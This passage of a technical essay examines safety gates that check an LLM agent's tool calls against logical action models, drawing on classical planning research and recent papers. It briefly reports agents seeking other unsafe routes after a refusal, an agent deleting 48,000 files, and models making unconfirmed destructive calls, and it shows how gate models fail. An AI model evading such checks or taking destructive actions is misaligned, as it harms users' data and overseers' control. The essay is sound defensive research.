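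Its main element is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a logical sentence. For the softbot, C is `written.to.tape(f)` ∨ `isa(f, file)`, which corresponds to the rule above. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions. The plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in C's variables,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left.

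The "if" makes this rule weaker than requiring C to always be true. Suppose C says that all of Al Gore's files are protected from reading, and one is already readable. The agent need not protect that file, but it must not expose any others. Without this exception, a single old violation would make every plan unacceptable. The exception also ensures that constraints never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. In contrast, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of ordinary first-order logic constraints is consistent.

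The exception can make the constraint too weak when C joins two conditions with "and". Weld and Etzioni say that `dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x))` forbids any change to P. By their definition it forbids nothing, since a contradiction is never true at the start. A sensible rule can have the same problem. If C is "record x is encrypted and backed up", C is false for any unencrypted record, so the agent may destroy that record's backup. Writing a separate constraint for each condition avoids this.

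The definition also does not protect anything the agent creates. Suppose the agent writes a report after receiving its command. The report did not exist in W₀, so C was false for it, and the agent may delete it without a backup. This makes it easy to clean up temporary files, but it also allows the agent to delete an hour of work.

A gate can instead compare each state with the one before it. It allows a call if, for every file, either C is already false or the regressed condition is true. For `mirror`, this simplifies to ¬`backed_up(f)` ∨ `on_disk(f)`, meaning that no file exists only in the backup. A file lost years ago no longer prevents the program from running. The gate now protects the agent's new report, but it also protects the agent's temporary files unless the developer excludes them from the rule.

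### Four repairs for a dangerous step

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its subgoals. Before adding an action, it runs the function `violation` on each of the action's effects and each constraint. The function returns the condition under which the effect breaks the constraint. For instance, an effect that makes P false breaks P ∨ Q only if Q is false, so violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q. A result of "false" means the effect never breaks the constraint, and "true" means it always does.

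Suppose the softbot considers `rm paper.tex`. Its effect is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file, and `violation` returns ¬`written.to.tape(paper.tex)`. The planner must then choose one of four repairs.

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner may add the action. This fails here, because `paper.tex` existed at the start.
- **Confront.** If the harmful effect is conditional, the planner adds a subgoal that makes its condition false before the action. `rm` has no conditional effect, but `mirror` does, and the agent could confront it by first copying `film.mov` back to the disk.
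- **Evade.** The planner makes sure that the condition returned by `violation` will be false after the action, and it uses regression to find out what this requires beforehand. For `paper.tex`, it adds a step that copies the file to tape.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the subgoal.

Disavowal can miss a violation when a constraint contains an "or". Suppose a file is on tape but not on disk, and the softbot has to clear both. It first restores the file to disk so that it can safely erase the tape copy. After erasing that copy, it deletes the file from disk, and the planner disavows this effect because the file was not on disk at the start. The file is gone from both places, although C was true for it in W₀. A gate that compares each state with the previous one would block the last deletion.

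A gate cannot add steps to a plan, so the language model has to propose the extra call that confronting or evading requires.

### Rules that need to hold only at the end

For some rules, `dont-disturb` is too strict. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and the user only wants them compressed again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni express this as `restore(compressed(f))`. With G for the user's goal and Wₙ for the final state, the definition is

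if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The last part makes an exception for anything the goal requires. If the user asks for an uncompressed file, the agent may leave it uncompressed. More generally, `dont-disturb` overrides the user's orders, and the user's orders override `restore`.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds steps to clean up, dropping any cleanup it cannot achieve. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided, because the planner does not go back and look for another way to reach the goal. Weld and Etzioni found no such case in the domains they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions there being easy to reverse.

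A `restore` constraint requires the agent to act, so a gate can enforce it only by refusing a final call such as `done` until cleanup is complete. The gate also needs a record of the initial state. The exception for the user's goal is harder to enforce, because a planner is given the goal G as a logical formula, but a language model agent is given an English request. The gate cannot determine from "find the invoice and leave it where I can open it" which files may stay uncompressed.

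Weld and Etzioni also sketched a constraint against wasting resources, and a "vigilant" agent that would stop people from harming themselves. They expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. A gate on the agent's calls could not provide vigilance, because the user's own actions don't pass through the gate.

In PDDL 3.0's later notation for rules over whole plans, known as trajectory constraints, the file rule becomes

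```
(always (forall (?f - file) (or (on_disk ?f) (backed_up ?f))))
```

Other operators require a condition to hold at the end of the plan (`at end`), before another condition becomes true (`sometime-before`) or by a deadline (`within`). A rule can also be a `preference`, which a plan may violate for a penalty, and this is close to `restore`. But `always` also applies to the initial state, so if a file is already lost, every plan is invalid. `dont-disturb` was designed to prevent this problem.

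A planner uses a trajectory constraint to determine which plans are acceptable, but a gate needs a condition for each call. Regression derives that condition directly from an `always` constraint. For `sometime-before`, the developer must first add a predicate that records the earlier event, as `access_granted` did for revocation.

### What the test costs and what it assumes

Each call to `violation` takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the number of literals (facts or negated facts) in the constraint, written as a conjunction of "or" clauses. For `delete` and the file rule, e is 1 and c is 2. Evasion adds the time for regression, and refusal takes constant time. The effect on the planner's search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and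 it may never stop. A gate avoids this problem because it doesn't search for plans, though the agent may still try many calls while looking for an acceptable one.

These results depend on assumptions that Weld and Etzioni state explicitly:

- The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state. For the disk, this means knowing of every file whether a usable backup exists.
- The agent is the only cause of change, so no user or other program edits, moves or deletes files while it works.
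- Each action is indivisible and has deterministic, completely predictable effects. A deletion cannot stop halfway.
- Each action's description lists every predicate that the action changes.

They conclude that the most important open question is how to relax the assumptions of complete information and a static world. Any of the four assumptions can fail on a real computer, and the derived precondition then no longer guarantees that the rule holds.

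### Constraints that forbid and constraints that imply effects

Weld and Etzioni needed the last assumption because they banned general laws from the agent's world model. Without such laws, a description of moving block A from B to C must state both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. It would be less work to write "a block with nothing on it is clear" once and let a program infer the rest. But Lin and Reiter (1994) pointed out in *State Constraints Revisited* that a sentence that is supposed to be true in every state can either forbid an action or imply that the action has a further effect.

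McCain and Turner's *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* simplifies an example from Lin and Reiter. An emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. If Y₁ means "block 1 is yellow" and Y₂ means "block 2 is yellow", the decree is ¬(Y₁ ∧ Y₂). Block 2 is yellow now, and someone proposes to paint block 1 yellow.

If we treat the decree as a restriction on actions, nobody may paint block 1 yellow, because no permitted state can follow. Regression gives the same answer. Painting block 1 makes Y₁ true, so the decree becomes ¬(true ∧ Y₂), which simplifies to ¬Y₂, and this is false because block 2 is already yellow. If we treat the decree as implying further effects, the program searches for a state in which Y₁ and the decree are both true. In the only such state, block 1 is yellow and block 2 is not, so the program infers that painting block 1 changes the colour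 of block 2.

Both readings use the same formula, so choosing between them requires knowing how paint and imperial decrees work. In this example, the wrong choice would cause a serious error in a gate. The gate would allow the painting, because the result obeys the decree in its model, and would then record block 2 as no longer yellow when both blocks were in fact yellow.

The opposite mistake is also possible. "A shared folder never has two owners" has the same form as the decree, but in many systems, making Bob the owner removes Alice as owner. A gate that treated this sentence as a prohibition would falsely block every transfer of ownership until someone had removed the current owner.

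*Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (McIlraith, 1997) describes Lin and Reiter's procedure for constraints that forbid. The procedure regresses the constraint through each action and adds the result to that action's precondition. In a model of a power plant's water supply, for example, the pump and manual filling must never be on together. Turning on the pump therefore requires manual filling to be off. Turning on manual filling, which already required the alarm to be off, now also requires the pump to be off.

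The constraints that imply effects have to be applied first. In the same model, turning on a working pump with a working power supply makes water enter a tank called the header. Suppose a safety rule forbids water to enter while a hatch is open. If the description of `turn_on_pump` lists only that the pump is now on, regression produces no condition on the hatch, and the gate allows the action even when the hatch is open. Once the flow of water is listed among the action's effects, regression produces the condition that the hatch must be closed unless a fault in the pump or its power supply would keep the water out.

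McIlraith offers rules of thumb for sorting the constraints. Sentences with an "if–then" arrow tend to describe causes, and sentences of the form "not both" tend to describe impossible states. But she knows of no provably correct way to sort them automatically, and the folder with one owner is an exception to the second rule. Her method also assumes that the model covers every way in which an action can change a fact, directly or indirectly. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) calls this assumption reasonable for industrial equipment with a fixed number of parts in a controlled environment, but an agent with a shell can install new software while it works.

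## What the model leaves out: the qualification, frame and ramification problems

Regression can only use what the action descriptions include. If the description of an editing tool omits that editing makes a backup out of date, regression can't recover that fact. Logicians in artificial intelligence have studied since the 1960s why such descriptions stay incomplete. They distinguish the qualification problem, which concerns an action's conditions, from the frame problem, which concerns what the action leaves unchanged, and the ramification problem, which concerns its indirect effects. They found workable answers, but mostly for programs that make plans, and the usual answer to the qualification problem becomes dangerous in a gate.

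### Conditions that nobody can list

*Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) explains the qualification problem with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions you add, someone can always think of another. The standard example, also McCarthy's, is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. *The Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 2001) points out that checking the tailpipe wouldn't rule this out, because someone could block it while the driver walks round to the front door.

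Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, separate three difficulties here, and `backed_up(f)` has all of them. First, the model's language may be unable to express a condition. For instance, a model with no predicate for encryption keys cannot express that someone has lost the key to the backup. Second, even if the language can express every condition, there may be too many to write down. Third, checking them all before every action may take too long, since confirming that a copy is fully readable means reading all of it.

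These authors were mainly concerned with whether an action succeeds, but safety preconditions are just as open-ended.

Thielscher also distinguishes strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, which let it run without its usual effect. A strong qualification of `back_up(f)` produces an error message. A weak one is worse, because the backup program may report success after writing an unreadable copy. The gate then adds `backed_up(f)` to the state and allows the agent to delete f.

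Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reasoning about Action and Change* that the problem starts before anyone chooses a notation, because every representation of a physical situation leaves something out. A better planning language therefore won't remove the problem.

### What stays the same

*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) illustrates the frame problem with a man called John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. An axiom states that waking up makes John awake, but none states that he stays awake when he eats breakfast, so ordinary logic can't prove that he is still awake afterwards. McCarthy and Hayes, who identified the problem in 1969, called the missing sentences frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that a model with A actions and F changeable facts needs about 2 × A × F of them. An agent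 with 20 tools and 50 predicates would need about 2,000, nearly all as trivial as "backing up a file does not change its owner".

STRIPS and PDDL avoid this work with the convention that unmentioned facts stay as they were. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues set out, achieves the same in ordinary logic and brings the underlying assumption into the open. Each fact gets one successor state axiom, which gives the exact conditions under which the fact is true after any action. Write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. With the tools `back_up`, `purge_backup` and `mirror` from the disk example, the axiom for backups is

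backed_up(f, do(a, s)) ↔ a = back_up(f)
 ∨ (a = mirror ∧ on_disk(f, s))
 ∨ (backed_up(f, s) ∧ a ≠ purge_backup(f) ∧ a ≠ mirror).

In words, f has a backup after an action if the action backed up f, if it mirrored the disk while f was on it, or if f already had a backup and the action neither purged that backup nor mirrored the disk.

This axiom has the same form as the regression formula, add(v) ∨ (v ∧ ¬del(v)), and regressing a condition means replacing the left side of the axiom with the right. It adds the variable a, which ranges over every action. `delete`, `rename` and any tool that the axiom doesn't mention are therefore treated as leaving backups unchanged, so 50 axioms can replace 2,000. The drawback is that, because it uses ↔, the axiom is true only if the right side covers every way the fact can change. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe this as an assumption of complete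 information.

The axiom above already breaks that assumption if the agent can edit files and `backed_up(f)` is supposed to mean that the current version has a backup. Suppose the agent backs up `thesis.doc`, edits it for an hour and then proposes to delete it. Since `edit(thesis.doc)` is not one of the listed actions, the right side reduces to the value of `backed_up(thesis.doc)` before the edit, which was true. The gate allows the deletion, and the hour's work is lost. Adding "∧ a ≠ edit(f)" to the last line repairs the axiom, but nothing about the first version would have alerted its author, since it was consistent and every proof from it was valid.

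The same assumption is easier to review when it is written as a list of the actions that can produce a given change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with axioms of this form. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. For backups, the axiom would be "if f had a current backup and now has none, the action was `purge_backup(f)`, `mirror` or `edit(f)`". The engineer who runs the backup store can read that and point out that old copies also expire after 90 days.

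### Effects of effects

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a switch that turns on a bulb, which lights the room and makes it possible to read there. They use it to show why nobody would want to list "reading becomes possible" among the effects of flipping the switch. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knew the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

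Deleting a folder, like pulling the wagon, has indirect effects. The direct effect of `delete_folder(d)` is that folder d no longer exists, but the damage comes from losing what was inside. Thielscher handles such cases with causal relationships, which state that one change brings about another under certain conditions. A program starts from the direct effects and applies the relationships until none produces a further change. Suppose the folder `old` contains the folder `drafts`, which contains `thesis.doc`, and the model has two relationships. Under the first, when a folder disappears, the folders in it also disappear. Under the second, when a folder disappears, the files in it also disappear.

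1. The direct effect removes `old`.
2. The first relationship removes `drafts`.
3. The second makes `on_disk(thesis.doc)` false.
4. No relationship applies any more, so the result is final.

Regressing the file rule through this complete list of effects gives the right safety precondition, which is that every file anywhere below the folder has a backup.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a simpler method for STRIPS. It divides the facts into basic ones, which actions change, and derived ones, which a program recomputes from general laws after each action. If `on_disk(f)` is defined as true only while every folder above f exists, `delete_folder` doesn't have to mention files. Both methods need someone to supply the laws. The agent that deleted 48,000 files by following junctions shows how easily a law can be missing. A model that includes only ordinary folders has no law connecting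 a junction to the files at its other end.

Effects can also combine. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues list simultaneous actions among the things that STRIPS cannot represent. In their example, lifting both sides of a table with a glass of water on it has a different result from lifting one side and then the other. An agent that sends several tool calls at once creates a similar problem. `delete(f)` and `purge_backup(f)` are each safe while f has two copies, so a gate that tests both calls against the same state allows both, and f is lost. The gate avoids this if it tests the calls one at a time and updates the state in between.

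### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's answer to the rowboat was to write that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then to assume that nothing does, except what follows from the known facts. His rule for making this assumption is circumscription. Let A be a sentence about a predicate P, and let A(Φ) be the same sentence with another predicate Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P in A means adding, for every Φ,

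[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

If a predicate Φ satisfies everything that the facts A require of P, and Φ applies only to things to which P applies, then Φ and P apply to the same things. P therefore applies to as few things as the facts allow. When P is "prevents the use of the boat" and the facts don't imply a leak or a missing oar, P applies to nothing, so the boat is usable.

Someone who then learns of a leak has to withdraw the conclusion. Logicians call circumscription non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. McCarthy noted that in a puzzle, a convention ensures that nothing unmentioned matters, but at a real river the result is a conjecture, which is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

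Applied to the frame problem, the same trick is to assume that facts persist unless something abnormal happens. Hanks and McDermott showed that this can fail, using an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits and shoots. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting with a loaded gun kills (and counts as abnormal with respect to staying alive), and that every fact survives every event unless that combination of fact and event is abnormal. Circumscribing abnormality should leave one story, in which the only abnormality is the death at the shot. But there is also only one abnormality in a second story, where the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both are minimal. The logic supports only what the two stories have in common, so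 it cannot prove that the person dies.

A gate built on such a logic would allow this shot if it blocks only shots it can prove lethal, but would block it if it has to prove a shot harmless before allowing it. Reiter's axioms avoid the ambiguity about whether the gun is still loaded, because they don't include waiting among the actions that can unload it.

A similar problem arises with qualifications. In Thielscher's example, a robot glues a block to the table, after which it should be unable to move the block. Plain circumscription also admits a minimal model in which the gluing fails for no reason, because that failure avoids the later abnormality. No action is possible in every minimal model, so the robot can do nothing. To fix this, Thielscher assumes away only the abnormalities that have no cause. Everything is normal by default at the start. Later, an abnormality arises only as the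 effect of an action, and it then persists like any other fact.

For backups, a tool `rotate_key` might replace the encryption key of the backup store. Its description would include the effect that restoring is now abnormal for every copy made with the old key. The gate would then refuse to delete the files behind those copies until the agent had backed them up again. It would still assume that every other file could be restored from its backup.

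### The same assumption inside a gate

A planner can hardly work without assuming that an action will succeed unless a problem is known. If it had to rule out every possible obstacle, such as a blocked tailpipe, it would never start the car. When the assumption is wrong, the car doesn't start, and the agent can detect the failure and make another plan. A gate that applies the same default to safety preconditions allows a deletion whenever nobody has recorded a problem with the backup. If the backup turns out to be bad, the file is lost, and because the deletion itself succeeded, no failed step alerts anyone.

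The default can even lead the gate to allow a risky action after a warning. McCarthy shows that circumscribing "A is a block or B is a block" gives the conclusion that one of the two is the only block. Similarly, if a monitoring tool reports that at least one of the two backup copies of `thesis.doc` is damaged, without identifying which, circumscribing "damaged" gives the conclusion that exactly one is damaged. This implies that an intact copy exists, so the gate lets the agent delete the original, even though both backups may be damaged.

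The opposite default is to block every call until the gate has ruled out every exception. This is sound, but nobody can list all the exceptions, so a gate that applied the rule literally would block every call. Dennett's second robot, R1D1, has this problem. Its designers make it deduce the consequences of its plan before it acts, and the bomb explodes when it has just finished proving that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot is supposed to skip irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the ones to skip.

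The difficulty is real, but the choice between an unsound gate and a useless one is less stark than it appears.

Whether a wrong assumption does harm depends on the kind of exception it overlooks, not on whether a planner or a gate made it. R1 was a planner, and its wrong guess still blew up its battery. A gate that wrongly assumes a car's tailpipe is empty does no harm, because the car just won't start. A gate can therefore assume that applicability preconditions hold, since the action will fail if they don't, and require evidence only for safety preconditions.

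Instead of ruling out the exceptions one at a time, the gate can have a program restore the backup of f to a temporary folder and compare the result with the original, byte by byte. If the two match, the copy is current and intact, the key still works, and no unforeseen problem prevented this restore. The test is slow for large files, and it doesn't cover what happens afterwards or whether the copy is on the same failing disk as the original. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that a copy that was good a minute ago is good now, but that is a much smaller assumption than "no one has reported a problem", and a developer can write it down next to the guarantee.

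A developer might also accept something short of soundness and weigh the costs. Let p be the probability that a call which passes all the checks does harm, H the cost of the harm, and B the cost of blocking a harmless call. Allowing the call is the better choice when

pH < (1 − p)B.

If losing a file is 1,000 times as bad as keeping one unnecessarily, the agent should delete a file only when p, the probability that the deletion loses it, is below about 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, an agent that makes 1,000 deletions has a 63% chance of losing at least one file, if the failures are independent. McCarthy was sceptical of using probabilities here, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of the odd possibilities they would have to assign numbers to, such as a sea monster that swallows the boat. A company can measure how often its backups are unreadable, but not how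 often something happens that it has never considered, so its estimate of p is likely to be too low.

The frame convention involves the same choice. By default, the gate keeps its `backed_up` facts after a call with no described effect on backups. The cautious alternative is to discard all of those facts after a call whose effects nobody has described, such as an arbitrary shell command, and check every file again. With 10,000 files and a tenth of a second per check, this takes about 17 minutes after each such command. If the operating system confines the command to one folder and the command can't reach the backups, only the files in that folder need a new check.

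Language models have much of the common sense that these logics lack, so one could ask a model whether anything about a call looks abnormal. *ProRAC* (2025), a method in which a language model works out the state after each action, shows some of the limits of this approach. Its errors resemble the three classical problems. The models sometimes overlooked an action's indirect effects, and sometimes added preconditions that the description didn't contain. An invented precondition only blocks a call that should have been allowed, but an overlooked effect can let through a call that destroys a file. A language model may therefore be useful for raising additional objections to a call, but it shouldn't be what gives permission.

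### Whether a closed software environment escapes

Thielscher contrasts the open world with the surroundings of Shakey, an early robot that pushed regular blocks around in a closed environment without unexpected disturbances. Some software resembles Shakey's environment more than the open world. The designers of an airline's booking system might decide that a reservation can change through only eight operations. Reiter's ↔ is then a claim about the program that an engineer can check by finding every piece of code that writes to the reservations table. The database definition also records indirect effects, such as the deletion of a customer's reservations along with the customer.

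For facts that the system stores, the frame and ramification problems reduce to reviewing a finite amount of code. The qualification problem remains wherever a predicate refers to something outside the system. The system can determine whether it has sent a refund to the bank, but not whether the money arrived, because the customer may have closed the account. A developer can choose to use only predicates about stored facts, but the guarantee then covers only whether refunds are sent.

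Fixing the list of operations also binds only those who have to use it. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) writes the next state of an agent's environment as

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ),

where sₜ is the current state, aₜ the agent's action and eₜ a further input that the agent doesn't choose. The successor state axiom for `backed_up(f)` has no eₜ. Airline staff with direct access to the database, a clean-up job that runs at night and a new release of the software can all change reservations in ways that the eight operations do not cover. Logicians call such changes exogenous events. A modeller can describe the foreseeable ones in the same way as actions, but the gate cannot refuse them.

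It may be easier to change the environment than to complete the axiom. Some storage services can block every deletion for a fixed period. If the backup store keeps each version of a file for 30 days and nobody can override this, no tool can delete a copy during that time, whether or not the model lists the tool. The store then makes the frame axiom for that copy true, and the modeller doesn't need a complete list of the tools that might delete it. This is probably the best answer to the frame problem for developers who control the environment, but it isn't available to others. An agent with a shell on its user's laptop works in an open world, because the shell can run programs that aren't on the agent's official list of tools.

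### Five errors in a model of deletion

The consequences of an incomplete model depend on where the error is. In each row below, the gate follows its model correctly.

| Error in the model | Example | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety precondition | `delete(f)` requires only `on_disk(f)` | Allows the deletion of `thesis.doc`, which has no backup | False allow |
| Surplus safety precondition | `delete(f)` also requires that nobody has opened f for a year | Blocks the deletion of `film.mov`, which has a backup | False block |
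| Forgotten effect | `edit(f)` leaves `backed_up(f)` true | Allows the deletion of a file edited since its last backup | False allow; only the old version survives |
| Missing indirect effect | `delete_folder(d)` removes d but none of its files | Allows the deletion of the folder that contains `thesis.doc` | False allow; the state still lists the files as on the disk |
| Change by someone else | The user erases the backup drive | Allows the deletion of `film.mov` | False allow |

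Of these errors, only an unnecessary precondition leaves the gate sound, because refusing a call changes nothing on the disk. For this reason, some methods for learning action models from examples deliberately err on the side of too many preconditions.

Forgotten effects and outside changes can also make the gate too strict. If the modeller forgets that `back_up(f)` creates a backup, or the user makes one by hand, the gate merely blocks harmless deletions.

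A wrong effect in one action's description can also make the safety checks on other actions give wrong results. Say `film.mov` was in the deleted folder. It has a backup, so deleting the folder did not destroy the last copy. But the state still contains `on_disk(film.mov)`, so when the agent later calls `purge_backup(film.mov)`, the safety precondition is satisfied and the gate allows the agent to erase the last copy. The description of `purge_backup` was correct, but its check relied on a state that another tool's description had made wrong. The check will keep giving the wrong result for every file from that folder until someone compares the state with the disk.

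Users also notice a surplus condition sooner than a missing one. A user who cannot delete `film.mov` complains the same day, and the developer removes the surplus condition. When a condition is missing, nobody complains until someone looks for the thesis. A developer who corrects the model only when users complain will therefore tend to end up with too few preconditions.

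## Writing, translating or learning the action model

If users' complaints tend to get preconditions removed from a model, its first version should include them. An engineer can write that version by hand, a language model can translate it from a manual or the tools' documentation, or a program can learn it from records of past runs. Most research on these methods aims to help a planner find plans that work. A missing precondition is much less of a problem for a planner than for a gate, so the accuracy figures in this literature need some care to interpret.

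### Writing the model by hand

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes SCLPlan, a robot planner that combines a language model with PDDL. A human expert writes the PDDL, choosing the predicates and giving each action its preconditions and effects. When the language model proposes an action, a classical planner looks for a plan that makes the action's preconditions true. If they already hold, the plan is empty and the robot acts. Otherwise the robot carries out the plan first, for instance by opening the fridge before it puts a bowl inside.

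GPT-4o and its smaller version, both from 2024, proposed actions that failed this check 23% to 37% of the time in most settings. Across seven plain language models, adding the check raised the share of household tasks completed in ALFWorld, a text simulator, by an average of 40 percentage points.

The expert's model can be incomplete. Byrd and colleagues ask users to "simply do the best they can", because the language model takes over wherever the PDDL doesn't cover the task. It does so often. On 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action, the symbolic planner's search for a complete plan supplied only 2% to 6% of the actions. Accepting these gaps is reasonable for a robot planner, because a missing applicability precondition shows up as a failed action, but a missing safety precondition doesn't make the action fail.

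A developer can also write much less than a full model. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) give each tool one of four labels, and each label implies a rule.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
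| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Create an event | Read the affected state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email | Get the user's confirmation first |

Each tool also has a flag for whether repeating a call changes anything further, and a "footprint" that lists the resources it reads and writes. The footprint of `update_event`, for example, is the one event named in the call. Footprints partly replace frame axioms, since anyone can search them for every tool that might change an event.

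A program replays recorded runs against these labels and counts violations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After fine-tuning on correct examples, it made none. Kovalenko and Redchych then tried 547 online-shopping tasks whose tools were absent from the training data. The original model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds, and two fine-tuned versions made 37 and 24. Writing the labels into the tool descriptions during training reduced the 24 to 19, which was not a significant change. The models had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, but not before destructive calls in general. A gate with the same labels would have stopped all of these calls, because the counting program needed only the labels and a record of what the user had confirmed.

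Such labels are too coarse because they apply to a whole tool. `delete` is labelled destructive whether or not the file has a backup, so the user has to confirm deleting `film.mov` as well, and after twenty such questions may confirm deleting `thesis.doc` without reading. A shell can run any command, so a cautious developer has to label it destructive, and the agent must then ask before listing a folder. Labelling also takes judgement. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, so a developer might label it an ordinary write, and the gate would then let every email through unconfirmed. Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

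### Translating descriptions of actions

In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) use language models to write PDDL from short English descriptions of each action. Their system, LLM-DMGR, uses a parser and two dictionaries to extract relations such as "robot at room". A language model then drafts each action, a program checks the syntax, and another language model checks for inconsistencies, such as two predicates with the same meaning. The system then runs classical planners on one sample problem using the resulting action model. If none of them solves it, language models exchange comments on the planners' error messages and revise the action model.

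On ten domains from planning competitions, the generated action models contained 98% to 99% of the true preconditions and 97% of the true effects, depending on which of two language models generated them. Planners using these action models solved 93% to 95% of the test problems, compared with 53% to 71% when a language model wrote the PDDL in one attempt. The worst results were on Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects, where planners solved 47% or 33% of the problems, depending on the language model.

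These numbers are less reassuring for a gate than for a planner. If 2% of preconditions are missing, a model with 50 safety preconditions lacks about one. In the τ-Bench runtime checks discussed earlier, agents looked for other unsafe routes after a refusal, so an agent may well find an unsafe action that the missing precondition would have blocked.

The procedure also does not penalize missing preconditions. It stops revising once any planner finds a plan, and removing a precondition never makes a problem harder to solve. A `delete` action without `backed_up(f)` would pass this test more easily than the correct one. The success rate on test problems has the same flaw, because it also counts only whether a planner finds a plan under the generated model. In the Movie domain, planners solved every test problem although the models lacked 15% of the true effects.

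The 98% to 99% figure is a better guide, since Liu and colleagues compared the models with the true ones and two people checked the matches. But it measures only what the models left out, and an invented effect can be dangerous too. If the model wrongly includes `backed_up(f)` among the effects of `compress(f)`, the gate will allow the agent to delete files that have no backup. The English descriptions were also better than the documentation most companies have, because language models had produced them from the true PDDL and people had then checked them.

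### Translating safety rules

*NEXUS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) translates dangers into rules for a simulated household robot. A language model rates each planned action as safe, potentially risky or dangerous. For a dangerous action, the system writes a rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences of states. For example, G ¬pour(liquid, electronics) forbids the robot from ever pouring liquid on electronics (G means "always").

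To reduce translation errors, the system describes the danger in three English sentences and translates each sentence into five formulas. It groups logically equivalent formulas, picks the most common one for each sentence, and then picks the formula with the most support across sentences. Cui and colleagues compared the results with hand-written formulas for 50 unsafe tasks, using GPT-4 (2023).

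| Method | Formulas with syntax errors | Semantic accuracy | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 20% | 61% | not reported |
| Vote among 15 translations of one description | 0% | 82% | 15 seconds |
| 3 descriptions, 5 translations each | 0% | 88% | 18 seconds |
| 5 descriptions, 7 translations each | 0% | 90% | 38 seconds |

Newer models would presumably do better. Semantic accuracy here measures how similar each formula is to the closest hand-written one, so 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the formulas were correct. A formula that is 88% similar to the right rule may still allow the action the rule is meant to prevent.

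Voting removes random errors, but if the language model makes the same mistake about a danger each time, the winning formula will contain that mistake. The system also writes a rule only after the language model has identified a danger, so voting on translations can't help with a danger the model never described. The system refused 89% of the unsafe tasks in the benchmark.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, add a test of the translation. Their starting point is a manual written for human staff, such as a company's rules for booking business trips, and a list of the agent's tools. Three language models work on it:

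- The translator writes the manual's rules as LTL formulas and constraints on the tools' arguments.
- The evaluator invents example runs and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant with the manual.
- The orchestrator coordinates the work and settles disputes by referring to the manual.

An ordinary program applies the translator's formulas to the evaluator's runs and reports every disagreement with the runs' labels. The translator then revises the formulas or contests the label, with an explanation based on the manual, and the evaluator reviews any objection. The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

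Suppose the manual requires a distance check before any booking. A translator might omit the route from the check, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would also permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. One example run with two routes is enough to expose this mistake.

The loop can't detect a misreading that both models share. Suppose a manual says "Delete a file only after backing it up", and the evaluator generates a run in which the agent backs up `thesis.doc`, edits it for an hour and deletes it. If the evaluator labels this run compliant and the translator's formula requires only an earlier backup, the two agree, and the formula lets the agent delete an hour of edits that were never backed up. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but no proof that the formulas capture every requirement. They add that human experts find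 such translation difficult too. It might help if the manual's owner labelled some of the example runs, since most people would find it easier to judge a run than to read a temporal formula.

### Adding records of what the tools did

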